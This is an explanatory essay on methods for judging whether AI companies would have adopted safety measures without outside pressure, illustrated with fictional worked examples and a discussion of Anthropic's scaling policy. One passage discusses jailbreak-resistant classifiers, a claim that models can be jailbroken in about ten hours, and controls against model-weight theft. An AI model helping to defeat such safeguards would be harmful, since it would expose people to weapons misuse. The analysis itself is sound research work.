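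In a group of ten insiders, two people can decide which answer looks surprisingly common. Suppose three of the ten say the company would not have published without the minister's request, and everyone predicted that 15% would say so. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. If two of the three had switched to the opposite answer, the scores would have been −0.41 and 0.06, putting the opposite answer ahead.

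Prelec's method can be used when the correct answer is unknown, but his argument that honest answers score best depends on a large group whose members start from similar assumptions. Variants for small groups rely on other assumptions. Respondents must also care about their scores, and a small cash prize is unlikely to outweigh an executive's shares or a campaigner's reputation. The method also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so people who share the same hindsight bias could all answer honestly and be wrong.

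### Counting true statements without revealing which

A list experiment protects people who are afraid to admit something. The researcher randomly divides them into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My company would not have published its framework without outside pressure." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the second group presumably agreed with the sensitive statement, but the researcher can't tell which people did.

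A list experiment needs no known answer, but ten people are far too few for one. Suppose the number of items each person counts as true has a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With five people per group, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 either way, on a share that must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 770 people per group. A large lab may have that many employees, but most would be guessing about a board decision. A list experiment suits questions that ordinary employees can answer from experience, such as whether a manager has ever told them to shorten a safety test.

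### Asking before anyone knows the outcome

Every method so far asks people to look back. A researcher who starts early enough can ask them to look ahead instead. Suppose a governor has to decide by the end of September whether to sign a bill that would make safety frameworks compulsory. In August, the researcher asks a manager at a company without one:

> If the governor signs the bill, what is the probability that your company publishes a framework with capability thresholds by the end of next year? What is the probability if the governor vetoes it?

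The manager puts the probability that the company publishes at 0.95 if the governor signs the bill and 0.6 if he or she vetoes it. The difference, 0.35, is her forecast of how much signing would raise that probability. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the governor vetoes the bill and the company publishes, the manager scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If it doesn't publish, she scores 0.36. In both cases her forecast of 0.95 goes unscored, because nobody will see what the company would have done under the law.

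A veto is more informative than a signature because it shows what the company does without the law. If the governor signs, the company will obey, as nearly everyone predicted, and the more important forecast, of what it would have done otherwise, will go untested.

One event also provides little evidence about anyone's judgment. Ten insiders' forecasts of the same decision amount to a single test, because their scores all depend on the same result. The researcher needs forecasts on several bills, summits or customer demands before she can tell whose are reliable. That is possible with ten respondents, but it takes years.

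The reason for a veto can also mislead her. A governor may veto a bill because the companies have promised to publish voluntarily, in which case the manager's 0.6 partly reflects the promise. The researcher can reduce this problem by asking about specific situations, such as a veto over cost with no promise from the industry. The forecasts also compare only a signature with a veto, so they miss any effect the threat of a law has already had.

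Insiders may also use a forecast to influence the decision. "We will do it anyway" is a good argument for a veto, and a manager with enough authority can make her own forecast come true. The researcher should therefore keep the forecasts sealed until well after the decision and promise this in advance.

Even an untested forecast is useful later because it records what the person thought before she knew the outcome. If the manager said 0.6 in August and two years later remembers saying 0.9, the difference measures her hindsight bias directly. The researcher should then be careful with the manager's memory of other odds that nobody wrote down.

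### A script for a safety framework

The script below is for a company that published its framework on 27 October 2023, after the UK Technology Secretary's request. It takes about an hour. The interviewer asks the numbered questions in the same words each time but can follow up freely. She doesn't mention the request until the fifth question.

1. "What was your part in the framework? Which drafts and meetings did you see yourself?"
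2. "When did you first see or hear of a draft? Please take me through what happened from then until publication."
3. "At the start of September 2023, what still stood in the way? When did each obstacle go away, and how do you know?"
4. "Which people or events outside the company came up in those discussions?"
5. "When did you first hear that the UK government wanted to see companies' safety policies, or might ask for them? What had your company already approved or paid for by then?"
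6. "Imagine that the minister never asked, but the summit and everything else went ahead. What might still have led the company to publish? What might have stopped it?"
7. "In that situation, how likely is it that the company would have published a framework by the end of November 2023, with thresholds and commitments at least as strong? Please give the lowest and highest probabilities that seem reasonable to you, and then your best estimate."
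8. "How likely is a framework that strong by October 2025? And how likely is any framework at all by then?"
9. "If it had come out later or weaker, what would have been missing? Would the company have kept it for at least a year?"
10. "Now imagine that there had been no request, no summit and no prospect of a law. How would your answers change?"
11. "Where you were unsure, was it because you didn't see part of the decision, or because it could have gone either way?"
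12. "Which document or colleague would be most likely to show that you are mistaken?"

The interviewer should give the two halves of the sixth question equal time to avoid pushing the estimate either way. If the answer to the seventh question is higher than the probability of an equally strong framework by October 2025, she should read both numbers back and ask which one the person meant. She should accept "I don't know" without pressing for a number, and record it as a range from 0 to 1.

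Some people will have seen only one step, such as the tests or the legal review. The interviewer should replace their seventh question with one about that step, for example, "Without the request, how likely is it that the tests would have been ready by the end of November?" If they name a document in answer to the twelfth question, the interviewer should ask to see it before she interviews the next person.

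## Combining answers from people with opposing interests

A lab manager, a former employee, an advocate and an official will probably give conflicting answers to these questions. A common remedy is *triangulation*, or checking a claim against sources that are unlikely to make the same errors. If the lab wants credit for its safety policy and the advocate wants credit for her campaign, the truth should lie between their accounts, and the researcher can use each to correct the other.

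The argument has three premises:

- The respondents are biased in opposite directions, so one overstates what the other understates.
- Each of them knows something about how the company reached its decision.
- Their accounts are independent, so a mistake in one account is no reason to expect the same mistake in another.

When everyone is talking about one decision at one company, any of these can easily be false.

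### How each premise can fail

A minister and a lab may each want the credit for a safeguard, yet both be happy with a story in which the minister asked and a responsible company responded. If a large customer had been demanding a policy since the spring, neither would have any reason to mention that, so both accounts would leave out the same cause.

People may also be biased in the opposite direction from the one the researcher expects. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) reviews how political scientists try to measure lobbyists' influence on European policy. He points out that a lobby group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that its opponents don't organize against it. In EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain that they have little influence and the other side has a great deal. A researcher who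 assumed that both were boasting would correct both answers in the wrong direction.

An advocate may know what she sent to a company and what the company published, but nothing about the months in between. If the policy contains an idea from her briefing paper, she will naturally think the company got it from her, even if its researchers already had the idea. Because she would give the same answer either way, her answer can't offset the manager's bias.

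The easiest premise to overlook is that the answers are independent. Suppose a newspaper reported in November 2023 that a company had written its policy in the four weeks after the minister's request. By 2026, the advocate has cited the article in a funding application, the official has pasted it into a briefing note, and the former employee, who worked in another department, has read it. All three repeat this to the researcher. If the reporter was wrong, they are all wrong, despite their different interests. Outside experts can have the same problem. Dür warns that they may repeat what academic studies have reported, or common beliefs such as "big companies are powerful."

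### Why the average is arbitrary

Suppose the manager estimates a 0.8 probability that the company would have published anyway, and the advocate estimates 0.2. The truth lies between the two figures only if the manager's is too high and the advocate's is too low. If the advocate was guessing, her figure could be wrong in either direction. If both relied on the same mistaken article, both figures could be too high, and the right one might be 0.1. When all three premises hold, the truth probably lies in between, though two independent mistakes can still be in the same direction. Even then, the researcher has learned only that the answer is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

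Splitting the difference at 0.5 also assumes that the manager and the advocate exaggerate by the same amount, and there is no reason to expect that. The average also depends on who agreed to talk. With three such managers and one advocate it is 0.65, and with three advocates and one manager it is 0.35, so a lab could raise the figure by making more of its staff available. Dür describes a similar problem in Brussels, where researchers tend to interview European Commission officials because they are the easiest to reach, even though those officials may have a stake in how people see an event.

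Averaging also discards the facts behind each estimate. The manager may have said 0.8 because she saw a draft in July, and the advocate may have said 0.2 because the company refused to meet her in August. Both can be true, and the researcher needs to work out what they imply together.

### Self-assessment, peer assessment and the researcher's own analysis

In 1999, Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren proposed a more systematic way to combine accounts. As Dür describes it, their "EAR instrument" combines an actor's view of its own influence (*ego-perception*), the other key players' view of that influence (*alter-perception*), and the *researcher's analysis*, which traces the steps from the actor's efforts to the outcome.

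A researcher studying a company's safety policy might start with an advocate's claim that her group persuaded the company to add capability thresholds. The researcher would then ask the company's policy lead and a minister's adviser how much the group had mattered, and compare the group's briefing paper with successive drafts of the policy. If thresholds first appear in a June draft and the paper arrived in August, the advocate is probably mistaken, even if the policy lead politely agreed with her.

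Dür objects that self-assessments and peer assessments measure perceived influence, which may differ from actual influence, and that they rarely establish what changed. People may also rate others strategically. A company might understate a campaign group's influence to make the group look unimportant, or overstate it to provoke a public backlash against the group.

The researcher's own analysis has different weaknesses. A gap in the recorded events may mean that nothing happened, or that people met in private and left no record. Visible effort is also a poor guide to influence. Farm lobbies may do little about a proposed EU farm policy reform because the Commission has already softened it, anticipating their reaction. Likewise, an AI company that expects a bill might publish a policy before any legislator contacts it.

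Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European fund to compensate victims of oil pollution. The fund was never set up, and the forum also succeeded in moving decisions to the international level. The case study nevertheless concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had influenced only technical questions. Two researchers could likewise agree on every fact about a safety policy and still disagree about how influential a group had been in shaping it.

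Combining the three methods doesn't remove these problems, and it takes more time, so the researcher can study fewer decisions. Dür also has no general answer for what to do if the methods give different results. He still thinks triangulation will often be more reliable than a single method. Tracing events tends to miss influence, while comparing the final policy with what each group wanted tends to overstate it, so using both may correct the errors. This resembles the argument for combining opposed witnesses, and it works only if the errors are about the same size.

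In 2004, Verschuren and Arts proposed a numerical method in which the researcher compares actors in pairs to see whose preferred outcome was closer to the final decision. The researcher then has to judge whether the actor's influence or something else explains the match. Dür objects that the method puts actors with extreme demands at a disadvantage, because it doesn't measure how far they moved the decision from where it would have been without them.

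Suppose a scale for safety policies runs from 0, for no policy, to 10, for a halt to all development. A company wants a 2 and a campaign group wants a 10. The company publishes a 3, but would have published a 1 without the campaign. Because the company's preference was much closer to the result, the comparison rates the company as more influential, even though the campaign tripled the policy's score. Verschuren and Arts applied their method to the talks that led to the 1992 climate convention and found the United States only slightly more influential than the oil-exporting countries, a result that Dür suspects is due to this flaw.

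### Weighting answers by the quality of the survey

Violette and Rathbun describe a rule that energy evaluators in Illinois may use to combine sources that disagree. For one type of household rebate, evaluators can estimate the share of free riders from a survey of customers and from a survey of the contractors and retailers who serve them. To combine the two estimates, the evaluator rates each survey from 0 to 10 on how likely the approach is to give an accurate estimate, how valid the data and analysis are, and how representative the sample is. Each survey's weight is its average rating divided by the sum of the two average ratings.

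For example, suppose the estimated share of free riders is 60% from the customer survey, which has an average rating of 7, and 30% from the contractor survey, which has an average rating of 3. The weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the combined estimate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%.

The rule is better than a simple average because other people can see the ratings and challenge them. But it can give a well-conducted survey a lot of weight even if the respondents are uninformed. Suppose a researcher interviews every advocate who campaigned for a safeguard and analyzes their answers flawlessly, but none of them knows what happened inside the company. She might rate the survey 0 for accuracy and 10 on the other two criteria, an average of 6.7. If she combined it with a survey of insiders that scored 10 on all three, the advocates' answers would still get 40% of the weight.

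A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the estimates it combines. If the customers and the contractors both overestimate the share of free riders, no choice of weights will correct the error.

For business programs, Illinois also has evaluators decide whether a contractor's recommendation to a customer counts as part of the program's influence. They check how closely the contractor was involved with the program, for instance whether the contractor had completed its training or signed an agreement with it. A researcher faces a similar decision when a lab credits "our consultant" with its safety policy. If a government institute had trained the consultant and sent her to the lab, her advice was partly outside pressure from the government.

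### Asking how surprising each answer is

Instead of averaging the answers, a researcher can ask how likely each person would have been to say what they said if the company would have acted anyway, and how likely if it would not. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the company would have acted anyway, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves things as they were. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

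> Odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains how to apply this rule to process tracing, the study of how a cause led to an outcome in a single case. The researcher states the rival explanations, judges how likely each is before considering the evidence, and estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

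They treat the evidence as the fact that a particular person made a statement, without assuming the statement is true. Suppose a president's close adviser tells a researcher that the legislature agreed to a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. The rival explanation is that the president's chief of staff bribed the legislators. The adviser would probably tell the truth if there were no bribes, but he might well tell the same story to hide them if there were. The story is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and how weak depends on how far the researcher trusts the adviser.

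The rival explanation also has to be specific. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect whose glove turns up at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible culprit is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possible culprit is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. "The company would not have acted anyway" is too vague, because it could mean that the company would have acted later, adopted a weaker safeguard or done nothing.

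A researcher with several witnesses multiplies their ratios, but she has to judge each answer in light of the ones she has already counted. Fairfield and Charman imagine a December interview that matches a newspaper article from the previous May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it. Once the researcher has heard the informant, finding the article is often less surprising and so adds less evidence. Fairfield and Charman suggest that it may be best to treat similar stories from similar sources, such as two government informants, as one piece of evidence.

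### A worked example

In this fictional case, a minister asked a lab to let an outside group test its models before release, and the lab began doing so shortly afterward. A researcher wants to know whether the lab would have adopted the practice within three months without the request. She starts from a probability of 50% and interviews four people.

The lab manager says the lab would have adopted the practice anyway. The researcher thinks the manager would almost certainly say this if it were true, but might well say it if it were false. She puts the probability that the manager would say it at 0.7 if the lab would have adopted the practice later or in a weaker form, and at 0.4 if it would have done nothing. She considers the first case twice as likely as the second, so the overall probability that the manager would say it if it were false is 0.6.

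A former employee says the safeguard would not have happened anyway. He left after a dispute and might say this even if it were false, but the researcher thinks he would be less likely to say it if he had seen the lab preparing to act. The advocate says her campaign was decisive, but she would probably say so whether or not it was.

The official who handled the minister's request gives up some of the credit by saying that the lab already had a draft agreement with the testers when he called. The researcher thinks he probably wouldn't volunteer this even if the lab would have acted anyway, but that he would be much less likely to if it wouldn't have.

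| What the researcher heard | Probability if the lab would have acted anyway | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: "We would have done it anyway" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Former employee: "They would not have" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Advocate: "It took our campaign" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Official: "They had a draft before I called" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.13 |

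Odds of 2.13 to 1 are a probability of 2.13/3.13, or about 68%. Without the official's remark, the odds would be 0.53 to 1, or about 35%, so that one remark changes the conclusion from "probably not" to "probably".

The manager's and the advocate's answers make little difference because the researcher expected them. If the advocate had denied that her campaign was decisive, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.1, or 2, and the final probability 83%. If the manager had said no, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the final probability 26%.

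### Changing the numbers

The researcher chose all these probabilities herself, so she should find out how much each one matters. The table changes one judgment at a time.

| Change | Probability that the lab would have acted anyway |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Start from 25% instead of 50% | 42% |
| Start from 75% instead of 50% | 86% |
| The manager would say yes with the same probability whatever the truth | 59% |
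| The former employee's grievance makes him almost as likely to say no if the lab would have acted anyway (0.45 instead of 0.2) | 83% |
| The official is twice as likely to mention a draft if the lab would not have acted (0.2 instead of 0.1) | 52% |
| The official knows of the draft only because the lab told him (0.3 instead of 0.1) | 42% |

If the official saw the draft himself, his statement is good evidence. If the lab's manager told him about it on the phone, he is partly repeating the manager's account, and a lab that wanted to look willing might have mentioned a draft even if it didn't intend to use it. The researcher can call the official back and ask how he learned of the draft.

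Suppose a second manager also says that the lab would have done it anyway. The lab's press office had given all of its managers the same account of the decision, so after hearing it from one, the researcher expects to hear it from the next, with a probability of perhaps 0.97 if it is true and 0.95 if it is not. The ratio is then 1.02, and the probability that the lab would have done it anyway rises only from 68.1% to 68.5%. If the researcher instead counted each extra manager as an independent witness with a ratio of 1.5, the probability would rise to 76% with one extra manager and 92% with four.

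A second manager who contradicted the press office would be more informative. On the same figures, the ratio for that answer is 0.03/0.05, or 0.6, which lowers the probability to 56%. The researcher shouldn't rely heavily on this number, because it depends on a small difference between two small probabilities. But it gives her a reason to keep interviewing managers and ask them what they saw.

Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound. The researcher takes the base-10 logarithm of the ratio and multiplies it by ten, which lets her add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. Fairfield and Charman suggest that decisive evidence should come to about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1. The four interviews in the example come to 3.3 decibels, close to the smallest change in loudness that people notice (about 3 decibels), so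 the researcher has learned only a little from them.

### What critics say about the numbers

Fairfield and Charman concede that their method involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" when researchers put numbers on qualitative evidence. In an appendix, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, they reworked Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites. They used six pieces of evidence to compare four explanations of a 2005 tax reform in Chile, then checked how much the result depended on their starting odds and likelihood ratios.

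The political scientist Sherry Zaks is more skeptical. Her *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020) calls the approach a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but concludes that in its current state it "introduces more bias than it corrects for" in many respects. She also counts the time it takes to learn as a drawback. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* with a much more positive view of the method's current state.

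Three pieces of evidence that each favor an explanation by only 3 to 1 turn even odds into 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If the researcher has overlooked a connection between the pieces of evidence, or left out a better explanation, this calculation will make her far too confident. This is especially likely in interviews about AI companies, because the witnesses have usually talked to one another.

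The best reply is that a researcher who avoids numbers has to make the same judgments anyway. Bennett (2022) reports a remark to this effect by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book. Humphreys thinks that Bayesian analysis makes those judgments more transparent and more reliable. Bennett isn't a neutral reviewer, since he had already defended the method with Fairfield and Charman, but the argument for transparency doesn't depend on him. Suppose two researchers hear the same four interviews, and one concludes that the lab would probably have acted anyway while the other thinks it probably wouldn't have. If they write down their ratios, they may find that they disagree only about whether the official saw the draft himself.

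The calculation is worth doing because it makes the researcher's reasoning transparent, but that is not a reason to trust the 68%. She should publish the individual ratios along with the range of results, which in the table runs from 42% to 86%. She can also let readers choose their own starting odds, as Fairfield and Charman suggest. A reader who starts at 25% or 75% can convert that to odds and multiply by 2.13, the combined ratio for the four interviews.

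The calculation also doesn't measure how much difference the minister made. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the environment and development research institute IIED, warns that the method can establish how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. The researcher still has to find out whether the alternative was a four-month delay or no outside testing at all.

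### Checking testimony against documents from the time

Documents written before the dispute are the best available protection against shared mistakes, because they can't contain later memories or repeat a newspaper article that hadn't yet appeared. But the people who wrote them had interests too. According to Violette and Rathbun, the letters that tell energy evaluators about a customer's earlier plans may come from the utility's own representatives. The utility gets credit for savings that the customer wouldn't have made alone, so a representative has a reason to describe those plans as modest. As with an interview, a researcher should ask how likely the representative would have been to write the letter if the customer had been planning to buy the equipment all along.

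In the example, the researcher can check the official's remark about the draft. Suppose she thinks the chance that a lab had a draft before the request is 0.9 if it would have acted anyway and 0.2 if it wouldn't have, since labs sometimes write drafts and shelve them. Proof of an early draft then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and proof that there was none has a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

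If the lab's files contain a draft from before the call, the researcher can use it in place of the official's word. The odds become 0.53 × 4.5, or 2.4, and the probability rises from 68% to only 71%, because she already largely believed him. If the files prove that nobody wrote a draft until after the call, the odds fall to 0.53 × 0.125, or 0.07, and the probability drops to 6%. Both calculations keep the other three ratios unchanged, although in the second case a manager who had also vouched for the early draft would deserve less trust.

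The researcher should therefore check the statement her conclusion depends on most, even if she has no reason to doubt it. She should also ask for every draft and dated message from the period. A manager who wants to prove that the lab needed no prompting will happily hand over the July draft, but may not think to include the August email in which the lab decided to shelve it.

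## What AI insiders have said about safety frameworks and laws

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky helped ARC Evals, the group that advised Anthropic on its first frontier safety framework, develop and pitch the idea of such frameworks. He began advising Anthropic on its framework about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He then led the rewrite of the framework, which was released in February 2026. On the day of its release, he published a long personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), in which he says directly whether one of Anthropic's safeguards would have happened anyway.

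Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is therefore a better witness to what the framework did from late 2024 onward, which he saw as an employee, than to the 2023 decision, when he was an advocate dealing with the people involved.

### Who prompted the first frameworks

Anthropic said in the opening pages of its 2023 framework that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. The company wrote this at the time, so hindsight can't have shaped it. Anthropic had little to lose by sharing the credit, because a respected partner made the policy look more serious and governments would be pleased to be mentioned. The statement is good evidence that some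 of the ideas came from outside, but weak evidence that Anthropic would have published nothing without them, since a company can borrow an idea that it was already eager to use.

Anthropic's own acknowledgment shows that ARC Evals, which later became METR, was already working on the idea of responsible scaling policies when Anthropic's framework took effect. The publication dates alone would suggest that ARC Evals followed Anthropic, because it published its own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), on 26 September, a week after the framework took effect.

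Karnofsky adds that the idea appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were roughly at their peak. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, had begun to warn publicly of catastrophic risks a few months earlier, and the Bletchley summit and a US executive order were about to follow. He hoped that if governments wanted strict rules, they would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a minimum. Otherwise, those practices might be the best anyone could get. This was one promoter's thinking about regulation, and Anthropic's directors may have had other reasons for saying yes.

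The answer also depends on which part of the framework is meant. Anthropic acknowledged that it had already promised many of the measures for its existing models, and that its rules for releasing them overlapped substantially with the White House pledges of July 2023. It would very probably have kept those measures for a while without ARC Evals or the UK minister, although the White House may deserve some credit. The rules for the next level of danger were new. Anthropic would have to protect a model at that level well enough that non-state thieves were unlikely to steal it, and could not release it until thorough expert testing had found no risk of catastrophe. The company expected these rules to be "difficult, binding constraints". An interviewer who asks only about "the framework" will get an answer that mixes the old promises with the new ones.

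The most helpful documents here would be Anthropic's earliest draft and a list of everyone who heard the pitch in 2023. The draft would show whether the company had thought of capability thresholds before ARC Evals suggested them. If the list shows that several similar companies heard the pitch and did nothing until the minister's request, advice alone was probably not enough for most of them. Christiano could say who responded and how quickly.

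### Who gets the credit for the frameworks that followed

In its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic claims that its framework encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, citing OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both did so within a few months. But Anthropic was an outsider to their decisions, like an advocate who takes credit for a lab's policy. It also has an interest in the claim, because it had always justified the framework partly by the hope of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

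The order of events is only weak evidence that Anthropic's example was decisive, because both companies had also received the UK minister's request, were expecting a summit and may have heard the pitch from ARC Evals. Suppose the chance that both would publish within a few months is 0.9 if Anthropic's example was decisive and 0.8 if the other pressures would have been enough without it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which is too close to 1 to justify much change in anyone's view.

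OpenAI mentioned on 26 October 2023 that it was developing its framework, just over five weeks after Anthropic's took effect on 19 September. OpenAI could have been reacting to Anthropic, or it could have started the work earlier. An OpenAI draft from before 19 September would be strong evidence against Anthropic's claim, while an internal message that circulated Anthropic's policy and proposed matching it would be strong evidence for the claim. The best witness would be whoever first proposed the framework at OpenAI, particularly if that person admitted to copying a rival, since few people would invent such an admission.

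British officials made a similar claim when they announced that six companies had published safety policies following the minister's request. By then, Anthropic's framework had been in force for more than five weeks. A researcher would want to know exactly which day in September the minister made the request, and when anyone at Anthropic first heard that she might.

### What the framework changed inside Anthropic

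The most direct counterfactual report in Karnofsky's account concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses, mainly chemical and biological weapons, better than they would have "in the absence of something very much like the RSP". (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.)

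Karnofsky's claim is well formed. He names the safeguard and considers what would have happened without the framework or any close substitute, so nobody can object that another internal policy would have done the same job. He says researchers prioritized building classifiers, which are filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the framework created pressure to do so. The work then required people from all over the company. Engineers had to build the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run, others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and someone had to decide which customers deserved exemptions. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a publicly declared goal, only some of them would have worked on the filters, and the protection would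 have been weak.

He advised on many of these decisions, which makes this part of his account hard to dismiss. But he also helped launch the idea of such frameworks, so he has an interest in their success. He was also defending a new version that relies on public goals rather than the threat of a pause, and his account supports that version because it credits a declared goal with most of the effect. He volunteers that he is "pretty uncertain" whether the protection was worth the effort, which makes him seem candid, but that doubt is about the value of the filters, not whether Anthropic would have built them anyway.

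In its official announcement, Anthropic also says that the framework led it to develop stronger safeguards. Karnofsky led the project that the announcement describes, so the announcement is not independent evidence.

A comparison within Anthropic is more useful. The company's strongest filters cover the uses that the framework singled out, as we would expect if the framework produced the filters. But Anthropic's researchers might have chosen the same uses anyway because they thought them the most dangerous. We could separate these explanations by finding a danger that the staff took just as seriously but the framework left out, and checking how well Anthropic protected against it.

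Anthropic says that some other companies have built similar filters against biological weapons, which allows another comparison. If one of them did so at about the same time without a comparable policy, Karnofsky's claim would look weaker. The comparison would not weaken his claim if they all had such policies or copied Anthropic's filters.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post disputes how much protection there is. The commenter's impression is that anyone can jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort, which is very little for someone planning to make a biological weapon, but the commenter admits to having spent only about five hours thinking about the subject. If the commenter is right, Karnofsky could still be right that the framework led to extra protection, but that protection wouldn't have mattered much. Records of how long expert testers needed to break successive models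 would show how much protection increased.

Even if Karnofsky is right about the filters, he has described the effect of an internal policy, not of outside pressure. To estimate the effect of outside pressure, we also need to know whether Anthropic would have had such a policy without ARC Evals, governments and other outside influences. Suppose a reader puts the chance that it would not at 0.5, and the chance that a company without such a policy would not have built such good filters at 0.8. Karnofsky's testimony is evidence only for the second figure. If that figure holds whatever the reason for the missing policy, the chance that outside pressure made the difference through such a policy is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

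It also provides little information about other companies. Karnofsky thinks these frameworks work mostly through employees who take them seriously. If a company adopted one only to look good, he expects the framework to have little or no effect and the company to abandon it once it becomes burdensome.

### A security standard with two meanings

Karnofsky is less sure about security. He thinks the framework led Anthropic to hire and build more in this area, focus on protecting its model weights, and put more work into egress bandwidth controls. These controls limit how fast data can leave the company's systems, so stealing a very large file takes much longer.

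Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the framework required. Some thought that even a skilled engineer with authorized access should be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic for the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover skilled insiders at all, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without the bandwidth controls, its most prominent measure. So two employees could agree about everything the security team did, yet one could say that Anthropic would have met the standard without those controls and the other that it hadn't met the standard even with them. An interviewer would have to ask each of them what the standard required before asking what would have happened without it.

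He also worries that the focus on model weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure in general. If so, without the framework Anthropic might have protected its models less well and everything else better. To find this out, an interviewer has to ask about more than the one safeguard, including what the security team would have worked on instead. The team's plans from before the framework would be the best evidence.

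### Laws that copy what companies already do

Developers can say with some justification that laws such as SB 53 merely formalize existing practice. Karnofsky's explanation is that, in the policy discussions he has observed, influential people care a great deal about whether a rule would slow the industry down, so it is much easier to require something companies already do than something none of them does. A requirement to have some kind of framework is a large part of the most promising laws that have passed or come close to passing, but he thinks none of these laws comes close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions.

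If he is right, the companies' claim is often true because legislators looked for rules that companies could already follow. The claim is then little evidence of whether the law matters, because a law can change how long a company keeps a practice even if the law didn't start that practice. Legislators' emails and early drafts would show whether they dropped stronger rules because no company was following them yet.

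Anthropic goes further and says that voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The sponsors and drafters of those laws would be better sources on this than the company. Anthropic also says it meets the new legal requirements partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which could help test the companies' usual claim. A researcher could compare it with Anthropic's voluntary policy from before SB 53 and mark every promise that appears only in the later document. If there are hardly any, the law did little more than formalize Anthropic's existing promises. The comparison would not show whether the law changed the company's behavior.

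### How much companies had already promised

The companies' existing promises are easier to measure. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

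| Part of the framework | Median company | A company with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

An AI company's claim that it already does what a law requires can be true of only some of the law's clauses. A law requiring companies to publish a framework would formalize what all twelve were already doing. If it also required a senior executive responsible for risk, most of them would need to make a new written commitment, since the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for involving internal auditors, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

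The limits of these scores favor the companies in some ways and hurt them in others. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also took their standard from much older industries and accept that low scores may be natural in a young one.

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges gives a very different impression. OpenAI came first with 83%, though it can't have scored more than 34% with SaferAI if it was among the twelve companies SaferAI rated. The studies don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues looked for actions that satisfied the wording of pledges the companies had agreed to, while SaferAI compared the companies' promises with a standard they had never agreed to. Apple came last in the White House study with 13%, but it had signed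 only in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that most use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause. SB 53's fines may encourage this, because a developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. To check, a researcher would need the lawyers' comments on drafts written just before and just after the law passed.

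### What persuades companies to do this work

Researchers have asked many people in industry about their motives, though mostly outside frontier labs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on "responsible AI", a broad term covering fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only two of the 161 used controlled experiments.

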